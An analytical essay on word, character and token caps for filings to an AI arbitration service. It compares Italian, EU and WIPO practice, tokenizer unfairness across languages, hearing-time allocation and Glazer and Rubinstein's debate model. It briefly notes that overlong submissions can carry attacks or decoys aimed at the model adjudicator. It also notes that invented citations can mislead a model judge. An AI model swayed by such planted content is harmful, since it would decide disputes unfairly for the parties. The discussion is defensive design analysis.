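- In 2020 the Council of State refused to consider anything after page 35 of an appeal, according to the Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio, another bar association. An entire group of the appellant's arguments came after that page.
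- In 2022 the Council of State held that a judge was free to read the excess or ignore it.
- In April 2023 Sicily's administrative appeal court held that a judge must always ignore it. Generosity to one party, it reasoned, would unjustly harm an opponent who had kept to the limit.
- In May 2023 the same Sicilian court dismissed a whole appeal because the grounds began on page 31, after the first 70,000 characters.

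Parliament replaced the rule with effect from 1 January 2025. Under the text in Certifico's *L. 30 dicembre 2024 n. 207* (2026), a party that exceeds the limit without permission may have to pay up to twice the court fee, whether it wins or loses. The judge sets the amount according to how far the party exceeded the limit and how complex or long the challenged decision is. The law left the character limits to the Council of State's decree.

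In March 2025 the Council of State applied the new rule to cases that were already pending. Cassatella (2025), in *Requisiti dimensionali degli atti processuali e jus superveniens*, prefers making parties pay to leaving their excess pages unread, but doubts that a court can penalise parties for documents they filed before the penalty existed.

Desiato explains that the courts of the European Union instead require a party to correct an overlong pleading, and suspend service on the opponent until it does. They do this partly because they have to translate pleadings. The Council of State did something similar in 2019, when it asked a party for a clear and complete summary of its complaints and said it would decide on the summary alone.

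| Response to excess text | Where | Does the judge read the excess? | What the party loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust legal costs | Italian civil courts | Yes | Money |
| Ignore the excess | Italian administrative courts until the end of 2024 | Some did, some refused | Possibly the case |
| Charge up to twice the court fee | Italian administrative courts since 2025 | Yes | Money |
| Require a shorter version | European Union courts | No | Time |

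Financial penalties preserve a party's arguments but do little to protect a model, because the adjudicator has already read the excess, including any attack or decoys in it, by the time the judge sets the costs. Penalties also let a party pay to exceed the limit. Twice the American Arbitration Association's $2,500 fee would be $5,000, an eighth of the disputed invoice, which would burden a homeowner far more than a large construction company. Returning an overlong submission for correction, as the European Union courts do, protects the model better.

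### Silent truncation and notice

The 2020 ruling has much the same effect as software that cuts a document at a fixed length, since everything past the limit is lost, however important. Suppose the owner is in an administrative court with a 70,000-character limit and writes 7,000 characters on each of twelve defects, 84,000 in all. The judge reads about the first ten. If the owner listed the defects in the order they appeared and the roof joint leaked last, the judge doesn't read about the most expensive repair.

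Truncation therefore favors parties who put their best points first, which lawyers usually know to do. A homeowner who begins with the history of the building may lose everything, as the appellant did in Sicily.

Italian lawyers at least knew the limit before they filed and could ask for more space. In the 2020 judgment, the judges also identified the page where they had stopped reading. If software cuts off a submission without notice, the owner may receive an award that does not mention the roof joint, and both the owner and the human arbitrator may conclude that the adjudicator found the evidence weak.

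A notice helps more the earlier it comes. A published limit, with a counter on the upload page, lets the owner choose what to cut, so the rule becomes an ordinary cap. A warning after upload is nearly as good if the owner has a few days to file again. A notice in the award comes too late for refiling and is of little use unless the party can reopen the case. The old Italian rule expressly denied an appeal over such an omission, and the AI Arbitrator's correction procedure would not cover it either.

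The opponent also needs to know whether the excess pages count. If the judge might read page 36, the contractor has to use part of its own allotment to answer text that may not count. The April 2023 ruling avoided this uncertainty, but its solution was severe. An operator can avoid it more gently by not sending an overlong submission to the opponent until the party that filed it has corrected it.

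### Excessive formalism

The European Court of Human Rights interprets the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights to include access to a court. States may restrict that access if the restriction has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. In *Zubac v. Croatia* (2018), the Court considered whether the litigant could foresee the restriction, who should bear the consequences of procedural mistakes, and whether the national court had been excessively formalistic.

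*Succi and Others v. Italy* (2021) concerned three appeals that the Court of Cassation had rejected under its principle of self-sufficiency, which requires an appeal to contain everything the judges need to decide it without consulting other documents. The European Court accepted the principle's aim but found a violation in one of the three cases. It particularly criticised the demand that lawyers copy out documents in full.

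That demand made appeals longer, and Desiato lists fear of failing the self-sufficiency test among the causes of overlong pleadings. A court that insists on full quotation and then penalises length makes two demands that lawyers cannot meet together. An operator could create the same conflict by requiring a quotation from an exhibit for every allegation, as the debate experiments suggest, and then counting the quotations towards the cap.

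*Succi* was about what an appeal must contain, so it does not settle whether a length rule can violate Article 6. A length limit alone is unlikely to do so, since the European Court itself allows applicants no more than 20 pages beyond its application form. Dismissing a whole appeal because its grounds began too late is harder to defend. The limit was foreseeable and the mistake was the lawyer's, which favours the state, but the judges refused to read arguments they could have understood. A surcharge on the court fee is much easier to defend, because the judges still decide the case.

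Article 6 binds states, and parties who freely agree to arbitration waive part of its protection, so it would not directly govern a private AI service. The questions courts ask under it are still a useful test of such a service. Silent truncation fails the first, foreseeability, because parties cannot foresee an unpublished limit.

### One round of 5,000 words

The Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) lets trademark owners recover internet addresses from people who registered them in bad faith. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, adopted the policy in 1999. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, is one of the bodies that administer these disputes.

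WIPO's supplemental rules allow 5,000 words for the grounds of the complaint and 5,000 for the response to them. Evidence goes into annexes, which do not count toward the limit. The respondent has 20 days to answer and gets four more on request. One or three panellists decide the case, almost always without a hearing. The complainant has no right of reply, so the respondent argues last, the reverse of the AI Arbitrator's usual order.

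A complainant must prove three things:

1. The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark.
2. The registrant has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The registrant registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

Domain-name disputes suit a hard limit because the policy fixes the number of issues. With 5,000 words, a complainant has about 1,670 for each of the three parts of the test, and the respondent cannot add more parts. The policy also lists examples of bad faith and of legitimate interests, so both sides know what to address. The panel can only cancel the name, transfer it or leave it where it is, so nobody has to prove an amount of money. Under the same limit, an owner claiming twelve defects would have about 417 words for each and would also have to prove the cost of every repair.

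The limit can still be tight when one complaint covers many names. With 40 names, 5,000 words come to 125 each. The registrant has often done the same thing with all of them, so one account of the facts may cover the whole group. The complaint would be much harder to fit if the registrant had acquired the names at different times and used them in different ways.

Domain-name panels sometimes deny a complaint because it is part of a wider business or contract dispute that belongs in court, and either party can take the dispute to court before or after the decision. A strict length cap does less damage when the losing party can still go to court. Arbitration awards are usually final, so an AI arbitration service that copied WIPO's 5,000-word limit would usually lack that safeguard.

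Parties nevertheless send extra filings. The UDRP's rules let the panel request further statements but do not give the parties a right to file them. According to WIPO's overview of panel decisions, panels generally discourage unrequested filings. A party that sends one should show why it is relevant and why it could not have included the material earlier. A complainant might point to an event after the complaint, or to an argument in the response that it could not reasonably have expected. If the panel accepts the filing, it may let the other side answer.

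This gives the panel flexibility, but a panellist usually has to look at a filing to decide whether to admit it, and cannot then forget it. With a language-model adjudicator, an operator could separate the two steps by asking for a 100-word explanation of why the filing is necessary and having a person, or a separate model, rule on that alone. The adjudicator would receive the filing only if it was admitted, together with the opponent's answer.

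### Characters, words and tokens

The same word or character limit can allow different amounts of argument in different languages. "Domain name" is two words in English but one in German ("Domainname"). Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a word count depends on the software that divides the text. Character limits are no more neutral, because a Chinese translation of an English submission needs far fewer characters.

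Token counts can differ even more. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared translations of the same sentences and found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. Tokenizers build their vocabulary from sample text, so they split text in languages that are rare in the sample into small fragments. Even for models that read single characters or bytes, the difference exceeded four times for some pairs of languages.

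The worst gaps have since narrowed. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it published token counts for the same greeting in 20 languages under its old and new tokenizers. The table uses three of these languages to estimate how much argument fits under a cap of 10,000 tokens. It assumes 7,500 words for English under both tokenizers and reduces the other languages in proportion, so the last two columns show how long each argument would be in English.

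| Language | Tokens for the greeting, old then new | Argument under the cap, old tokenizer | Argument under the cap, new tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27, then 24 | 7,500 words | 7,500 words |
| Italian | 34, then 28 | 5,960 words | 6,430 words |
| Gujarati | 145, then 33 | 1,400 words | 5,450 words |

These figures are only rough estimates of the problem's size, because one greeting is a poor sample of legal writing. Newer models may also use different tokenizers, so an operator has to measure its own.

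If the owner writes in Gujarati and the contractor in English, each with 10,000 tokens, the old tokenizer gives the owner the equivalent of 116 English words for each of the twelve defects. An owner writing in English would have 625. The new tokenizer raises the Gujarati figure to about 450, still more than a quarter below the English one. If both parties write in Gujarati, the cap affects them equally but leaves them less room than parties who both write in English.

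The operator could require one language, as the UDRP's rules usually do by choosing the language of the registration agreement, but that shifts the burden to the party who has to pay for a translation. A better method would be to translate a few submissions from closed cases into each language the service accepts, measure their length in characters, and set each language's limit in proportion. The software can still cap tokens to protect the context window, provided the cap is high enough for an ordinary submission in any of those languages.

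## Equal time in arbitration hearings, and a model of a listener with limited capacity

Arbitrators who hear witnesses in person have to limit hours as well as words. Many use a chess clock, which gives each side a fixed total time for the whole hearing to use as it chooses. A timekeeper stops one side's clock and starts the other's when the other side takes the floor. The written equivalent is a pooled budget, a single word limit that a party divides among its turns and issues as it likes.

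### Twelve hours each

Suppose a larger version of the building dispute, with millions at stake, goes to a five-day hearing of six hours a day. The arbitrators keep six of the 30 hours for their own questions and procedural points, leaving 12 hours for each side. A side's clock runs during its statements and whenever its lawyer questions a witness, including the other side's witnesses. An evasive witness therefore uses up the questioner's time. When a clock reaches zero, that side can ask nothing more unless the arbitrators grant extra time.

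The contractor calls one witness and the owner calls four: an engineer, a roofer, a timber expert and a surveyor. Witnesses in arbitration normally give their main evidence in writing, so the parties spend most of the hearing cross-examining each other's witnesses. At two hours per witness, the contractor spends eight of its 12 hours on the owner's witnesses and has four left for everything else, while the owner spends two and has ten left. On these figures, the owner has more to prove but also more time to spare, and the contractor has the better case for extra hours.

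The burden of proof is an argument for giving the owner more time. If the arbitrators remain undecided about a defect, the owner loses on that point, so running out of time on the roof joint hurts the owner more than the contractor. The owner also has more claims to explain. Federal appeals courts accept unequal shares, since an appellant usually gets 60% of the words allowed in the briefs.

Arbitrators set the shares before the hearing, when they know how many claims and witnesses each side has listed but not how many matter. A formula based on either number rewards the side that lists more. One compromise is to give each side ten hours, hold back the other four, and hand them out during the hearing to whichever side needs them.

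### "Full" and "reasonable" opportunity

The law leaves arbitrators a good deal of freedom in dividing hearing time. Many countries base their arbitration statutes on the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 1985. Article 18 requires arbitrators to treat the parties "with equality" and to give each "a full opportunity of presenting his case".

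The Singapore Court of Appeal explained in *China Machine New Energy Corporation v Jaguar Energy Guatemala LLC* (2020) that the drafters did not mean "full" literally. A literal reading would rule out almost any cap. An early draft promised the opportunity "at any stage of the proceedings", but the drafters deleted those words because a party could use them to prolong the case. One member proposed replacing "full" with "adequate", and the International Bar Association suggested "full and proper". The drafters kept "full" because they thought it clear enough that the right did not entitle anyone to obstruct or delay.

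UNCITRAL also publishes arbitration rules that parties can adopt in their contracts. The 1976 version promised a full opportunity at any stage. A later draft offered only "an opportunity" at an appropriate stage, and the final text (UNCITRAL, 2010) promised a "reasonable opportunity". In practice the "full" and "reasonable" standards differ less than their wording suggests, because the tests that courts apply under Article 18, as collected in UNCITRAL's *Digest of case law* (2012), already refer to a reasonable opportunity to present evidence and argument.

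### Challenges to awards

Rulings about a chess clock or a page limit alone seem rare. The nearest cases concern short deadlines, refused hearings and late evidence, and the complaining party usually loses.

In *China Machine*, an owner ended a construction contract and claimed the cost of finishing the work from the contractor. The owner kept producing cost documents until 5 June 2015, a month before the hearing. For part of the case, the arbitrators let only the contractor's lawyers and experts see some of those documents. On 25 June the contractor filed a new expert report and six witness statements. The arbitrators excluded the report and told the owner that it need not answer material that had arrived too late for a meaningful response. After losing, the contractor argued that it had not had a fair chance to test the owner's figures.

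The first judge rejected this, largely because the contractor had agreed to the timetable, its lawyers had repeatedly said they could meet it, and it had changed parts of its legal team several times. The appeal court upheld that decision, according to Arbitration Law Monthly's *Serious irregularity*. A cut-off can also serve equality, since admitting the late filings would have left the owner with evidence it had no time to answer.

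Parties who agree to a procedure will find it hard to challenge later. Global Arbitration News' *District Court Confirms Arbitral Award Despite Arbitrator Decision to Deny Discovery* (2022) reports an American case in which the parties had agreed to file their submissions within seven days of the arbitrator's appointment and to have an award 30 days later. The arbitrator refused discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents, because the agreement left no time for it, and refused an evidentiary hearing because the agreement did not provide for one. The court confirmed the award.

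Challenges do sometimes succeed. In the Singapore High Court's *Sai Wan Shipping Ltd v Landmark Line Co, Ltd* (2022), a documents-only case, the tribunal made a peremptory order, which sets a final deadline with a penalty for missing it, without first letting the affected party address it. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), this breached natural justice. UNCITRAL's digest includes a New Zealand case in which an arbitrator unilaterally set a hearing date and refused every request to move it, and the court found that the party had no reasonable opportunity to present its case. In another, a court set aside an award partly because someone had accidentally left a document out of the file given to one party. An operator whose software omits an exhibit without warning might face a similar complaint.

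Fear of such challenges can make human arbitrators too generous. IBA (2018), a draft report for the International Bar Association, describes parties' complaints that tribunals grant requests they should refuse because they worry that a court will set the award aside. Software that automatically enforces a cap risks being too strict, because nobody considers a request for more space unless the operator provides a way to make one.

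### The contractor and the owner under both standards

Suppose the contractor and the owner each get 3,000 words, and the owner loses on three defects because its evidence was too thin. Identical caps satisfy the equality requirement on their face, so the owner would have to rely on its right to an opportunity to present its case. Singapore's Court of Appeal requires a party to show which rule of natural justice the arbitrators breached, how they breached it, how the breach was connected to the award, and how it prejudiced or could have prejudiced the party.

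The owner would probably fail on the second point if it had accepted the cap and never asked for more. The digest describes Article 18 as protection against serious misconduct by arbitrators, not against a party's own failures or strategic choices. The owner's position is much stronger if it asked for another 1,500 words before the deadline, listed the three defects that needed them, and was refused without reasons. If the award then rejects those defect claims for lack of detail, the refusal clearly affected the result. A "reasonable" standard would hardly change either outcome.

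The contractor could complain in turn if the arbitrators gave the owner 6,000 words and left the contractor with 3,000. The arbitrators could cite the twelve defects to justify the difference, but the contractor has to answer all twelve. It is safer to raise both caps to 6,000, since the contractor need not use the extra words. However, the higher caps allow a longer record and a larger gap in length between the two submissions, which could matter if the model favours longer text.

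These tests would not govern every case in the AI Arbitrator service. Federal law controls most commercial arbitration in the United States, and it lets a court set aside an award if the arbitrators refused to hear evidence material to the dispute. A length cap that counts exhibits is more vulnerable to that objection than one that counts only argument.

### Caps per issue and pooled budgets

Equal treatment in law allows several ways of dividing the words. The table compares three of them for the 13 issues in the building dispute (the invoice and the twelve defects). It assumes that each side has two turns, that the contractor needs 900 words for the invoice, that the owner needs 1,500 words for the roof joint, and that the owner accepts the invoice as genuine and relies only on the defects.

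| Rule for each party | Contractor on the invoice | Contractor on each defect | Owner on the roof joint | Owner on each other defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words in each of two turns | 900 | 250 | 1,500 | 409 |
| 500 words per issue, not transferable | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 6,000 words in all, spent freely | 900 | 425 | 1,500 | 409 |

The owner's totals are the same in the first and last rows, but the timing differs. With 3,000 words per turn, the owner has only 1,500 left in its first filing after covering the roof joint, or 136 for each of the other eleven defects. It has to save the rest of its evidence for its reply, which the contractor may have no turn left to answer. A pooled budget lets the owner put its evidence in the first filing.

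A cap per issue gives both sides the same space on every question, so it looks the fairest of the three. But it allows only a third of the words needed to argue the roof joint, and it allows 500 words on the cracked step even if neither side can use them.

The same cap gives the owner a reason to invent issues. An owner with three real complaints has 1,500 words for defects, and adding nine doubtful ones raises that to 6,000. The contractor gets the same increase, so the allotments stay equal, but the longest possible record grows from 4,000 words to 13,000. With 40 listed issues, each side could file 20,000 words, enough for many of the long attacks that a cap should exclude. The owner can also easily evade the rule against moving words between issues by listing one leak as four defects (the joint, the flashing, the sealant and the stained ceiling) and writing 2,000 words about it.

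Under a pooled budget of 6,000 words, an owner who invents issues has less space for each one. Three complaints get 2,000 words each, but twelve get 500 each. The owner can still add nine bare allegations of ten words apiece. If each takes the contractor 100 words to refute, the owner uses 90 words and the contractor 900. After also dealing with the invoice, the contractor would have 4,200 words left for the real defects, which is tolerable. An operator that wants a cap per issue could copy this protection by adding an overall ceiling and letting the arbitrator merge overlapping issues before the parties write.

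### A listener who hears two arguments

The rules discussed so far limit the parties and leave the adjudicator to weigh whatever they file. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked how the adjudicator should weigh arguments when it can hear only a few. The paper uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, and its example is small enough to check by hand.

Two debaters argue for different outcomes, and a listener must choose between them. Each of five aspects favours one debater or the other, and the listener wants the outcome that at least three aspects support. Both debaters know which side each aspect favours, but the listener does not. A debater can prove any aspect that favours it, cannot lie, and wants to win whatever the truth is.

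With five two-way aspects there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible situations. If one debater could present three proofs, the listener would never go wrong, since only a debater who deserves to win has three. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore allow only two proofs in total and look for the rules that produce the fewest mistakes:

| Format | How the listener decides | Mistakes in 32 situations |
|---|---|---|
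| One debater presents two proofs | Any two win | 10 |
| One debater presents two proofs | Both must come from aspects 1–3, or both from 4–5 | 4 |
| Both present one proof at the same time | Best possible rule | 5 |
| One presents a proof, the other replies with one | Best possible rule | 3 |

The figure for simultaneous proofs is five because the listener has a one-half chance of being wrong in each of ten situations. In the second row, where only one debater speaks, all four mistakes favour that debater. The one-speaker format still produces fewer mistakes than the simultaneous format, which treats the debaters most alike. A tribunal could not adopt the one-speaker format, because hearing only one party would plainly breach Article 18.

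The format with a reply does best, but only with an odd-looking rule. Suppose the contractor should be paid if at least three of five pieces of work are sound. The contractor proves that one is sound, and the owner wins only by proving that a particular other piece is defective:

| Contractor proves sound | Owner must prove defective |
|---|---|
| 1. Roof joint | Step |
| 2. Step | Porch timber or back door |
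| 3. Porch timber | Gutter |
| 4. Gutter | Step or back door |
| 5. Back door | Roof joint or gutter |

Suppose the roof joint, step and gutter are sound and the other two pieces are defective, so the contractor deserves to win. The contractor opens by proving that the roof joint is sound. The owner could answer this only by proving that the step is defective, which it isn't. The owner instead proves that the porch timber is the wrong grade, and so loses.

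A listener who only counted proofs would have one on each side and no way to choose. Under the rule, the owner's reply also amounts to an admission that it could not show the step was defective. The listener therefore learns from two proofs that the roof joint and the step are sound and the porch timber is not. The gutter and the back door remain unknown, and the contractor deserves to win unless both are defective, so the listener can be 75% confident in ruling for the contractor.

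The rule still fails in three situations. The contractor wins with only two of the five pieces sound if those two are the roof joint and the step, or the porch timber and the gutter. The contractor loses with three sound pieces if they are the roof joint, porch timber and back door, because the owner has a winning answer to each.

### Why identical proofs get different weight

Each aspect counts equally towards the right answer, yet the listener gives the same proof different weight depending on what it answers. Proof about the step defeats proof about the roof joint, but proof about the porch timber does not. Proof about the roof joint doesn't defeat proof about the porch timber either, so the contractor can open with either and survive a reply based on the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule in their example contains at least one such pair.

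A listener who gave all proofs the same weight would ignore what a debater's choice of proof can reveal. If each side presents one proof, counting proofs produces a tie whenever both sides have something to prove. Always awarding ties to the contractor would give the wrong result in the 15 situations in which the contractor has one or two sound pieces, and always awarding them to the owner would do so in the 15 in which the contractor has three or four. The best rule makes only three mistakes because it treats a missing answer as evidence.

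People seem to reason somewhat like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most capital cities. An opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and the students had to reply with one of four cities where it had improved. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, although its distance from Bangkok is irrelevant to the question. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. These small surveys measured what speakers think will persuade, so they don't show that listeners are persuaded. But they suggest that an owner who answers a point about the roof with a point about the porch may look evasive to a person, and perhaps to a model trained on what people write.

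Parties could not be expected to memorise the table above, and Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that real rules have to be simple enough to state in ordinary language. One such rule would require the owner to answer a point about the roof (the joint or the gutter) with the other roof point, and any of the remaining three points with another of those three. This rule leads to seven mistakes, compared with four when one debater speaks alone under a similarly simple rule.

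### Where the example departs from a dispute

The two-proof limit causes every mistake in this example. It reasonably describes a tired arbitrator at the end of a hearing, but it poorly describes a language model that can read hundreds of thousands of words. The paper gives no reason to restrict the evidence if the adjudicator can take in all of it.

Several other assumptions also fail:

- **Nobody can lie.** In a real case, an inspection report may be wrong, and the other side needs words to say why.
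- **Both sides know everything.** The owner may have hidden an email, and the contractor may never have seen inside the roof after it leaked.
- **All aspects count the same and are independent.** A roof joint can cost far more to repair than a step, and one careless worker may have caused both faults.
- **One side wins everything.** An arbitrator can award part of the invoice.
- **Both sides play perfectly.** In the worked case, the contractor wins only by opening with the roof joint. If it opens with the step or the gutter, the owner has a winning reply.

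An adjudicator that assumed each party argued its case perfectly would treat every gap in a submission as an admission. This would hurt a homeowner without a lawyer most, because they might not know which points needed an answer. Under a word cap, it would also hurt parties who had run out of room.

Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a format that may be more useful to an operator. It always leads to the right decision and needs only one proof. The contractor names three pieces of work as sound, and the owner wins if it can prove that any of them is defective. A contractor who deserves to win can name three sound pieces, but any other contractor must include at least one defective piece. An operator could similarly let parties list their points briefly and spend the evidence budget only on those the other side disputes. This works less well when one false item is hard to find, as with the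 64 site logs in the earlier debate example.

The order of speaking and the side a party is on may matter too. In *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias*, the economist Spiegler models debates over several issues and finds that arguments against a proposal influence the outcome more than arguments for it, and that the outcome can favour the status quo. If disputes worked that way, the owner would benefit, since the invoice is unpaid when the case begins. However, Spiegler's debates are about choosing policies, and the law already has a rule for doubtful cases, the burden of proof.

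### Parties without lawyers under a cap

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, report that at least one party represented themselves in 27% of US federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019, and in about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases that state courts receive each year.

Filings by people without lawyers differ from lawyers' filings in ways that matter under a word limit. Judges and court clerks surveyed by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, complained of submissions that were hard to read, left out material information or buried the important facts in a long story. In an experiment that Lou and Shin describe, lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. The lay drafters reported the legally relevant details less effectively, and retired judges who did not know who had written each claim rated the lay claims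 lower overall, though some lay drafters did well and some lawyers did poorly.

Suppose that 90% of a lawyer's words are relevant to the issues, and 60% of a homeowner's. (Both figures are invented.) Under a 3,000-word cap, the lawyer has 225 useful words for each of the twelve defects and the homeowner has 150. Without a cap, the homeowner could match the lawyer by writing 4,500 words. The cap therefore prevents less skilled writers from including everything, which is their main way to compensate. But it also leaves less irrelevant text in which the adjudicator might overlook a fact, and it stops a well-funded opponent from filing 9,000 words in reply.

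To test how such writing affects models, Lou and Shin altered 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law exams. They added typing errors to every second, third or fourth word, and they put sentences describing beautiful scenery around or inside the questions. Three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) generally became less accurate, and the alterations changed which of them scored best.

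Lou and Shin call the test a primer and draw no firm conclusions from it, which seems right. With 100 questions, a score of around 50% could move five points by chance. Few real filings have an error in every fourth word, and the models tested were small and old by 2026. The experiments on long records found that current strong models perform well despite unrelated padding.

A missing fact is harder to notice than a typing error and probably does more harm, because no model can recover a repair date that the owner never mentioned. In one study that Lou and Shin cite, models given incomplete instructions guessed at the missing details 41.1% of the time.

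### Drafting help from a language model

A homeowner can now have a language model write the submission, which should help with the problems a cap makes worse. The model can correct the spelling, cut the history of the building and fit twelve defects into 3,000 words. It can't add a fact the homeowner leaves out, and it might not ask for the missing fact.

Lou and Shin argue that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because a lawyer gives the model an ordered set of relevant facts and can spot mistakes in the draft, which a lay person often can't do. They also cite research in which training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer when they should. Their argument is plausible, but they do not measure the gap, and their own test used damaged exam questions, not drafting.

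Other evidence is indirect. In Suttle and Lillis's appeal cases, the strongest model advocate kept a large advantage over the weakest under an equal word limit. So if both parties use models, part of the advantage may shift from the party with the better lawyer to the party with the better model. Self-represented parties have also filed documents with invented citations in court. Such citations can mislead a model judge if nobody checks them, and a party who is caught can lose the case.

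Researchers could test this directly by extending the experiment with lay and professional drafters. They could give both groups the same file and a 3,000-word cap, let half of each group use a model, and have judges rate the submissions without knowing who wrote them. If the model raised the lay drafters' ratings more than the lawyers', it would have narrowed the gap. Repeating the test without a cap would show how much of the change came from better use of limited space.

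Until someone runs it, an operator can deal with omissions more directly by asking every party the same short questions about each defect: where it is, when it appeared, what the repair costs and which document proves it. If the answers don't count towards the cap, the homeowner can supply the missing repair date without cutting any argument.
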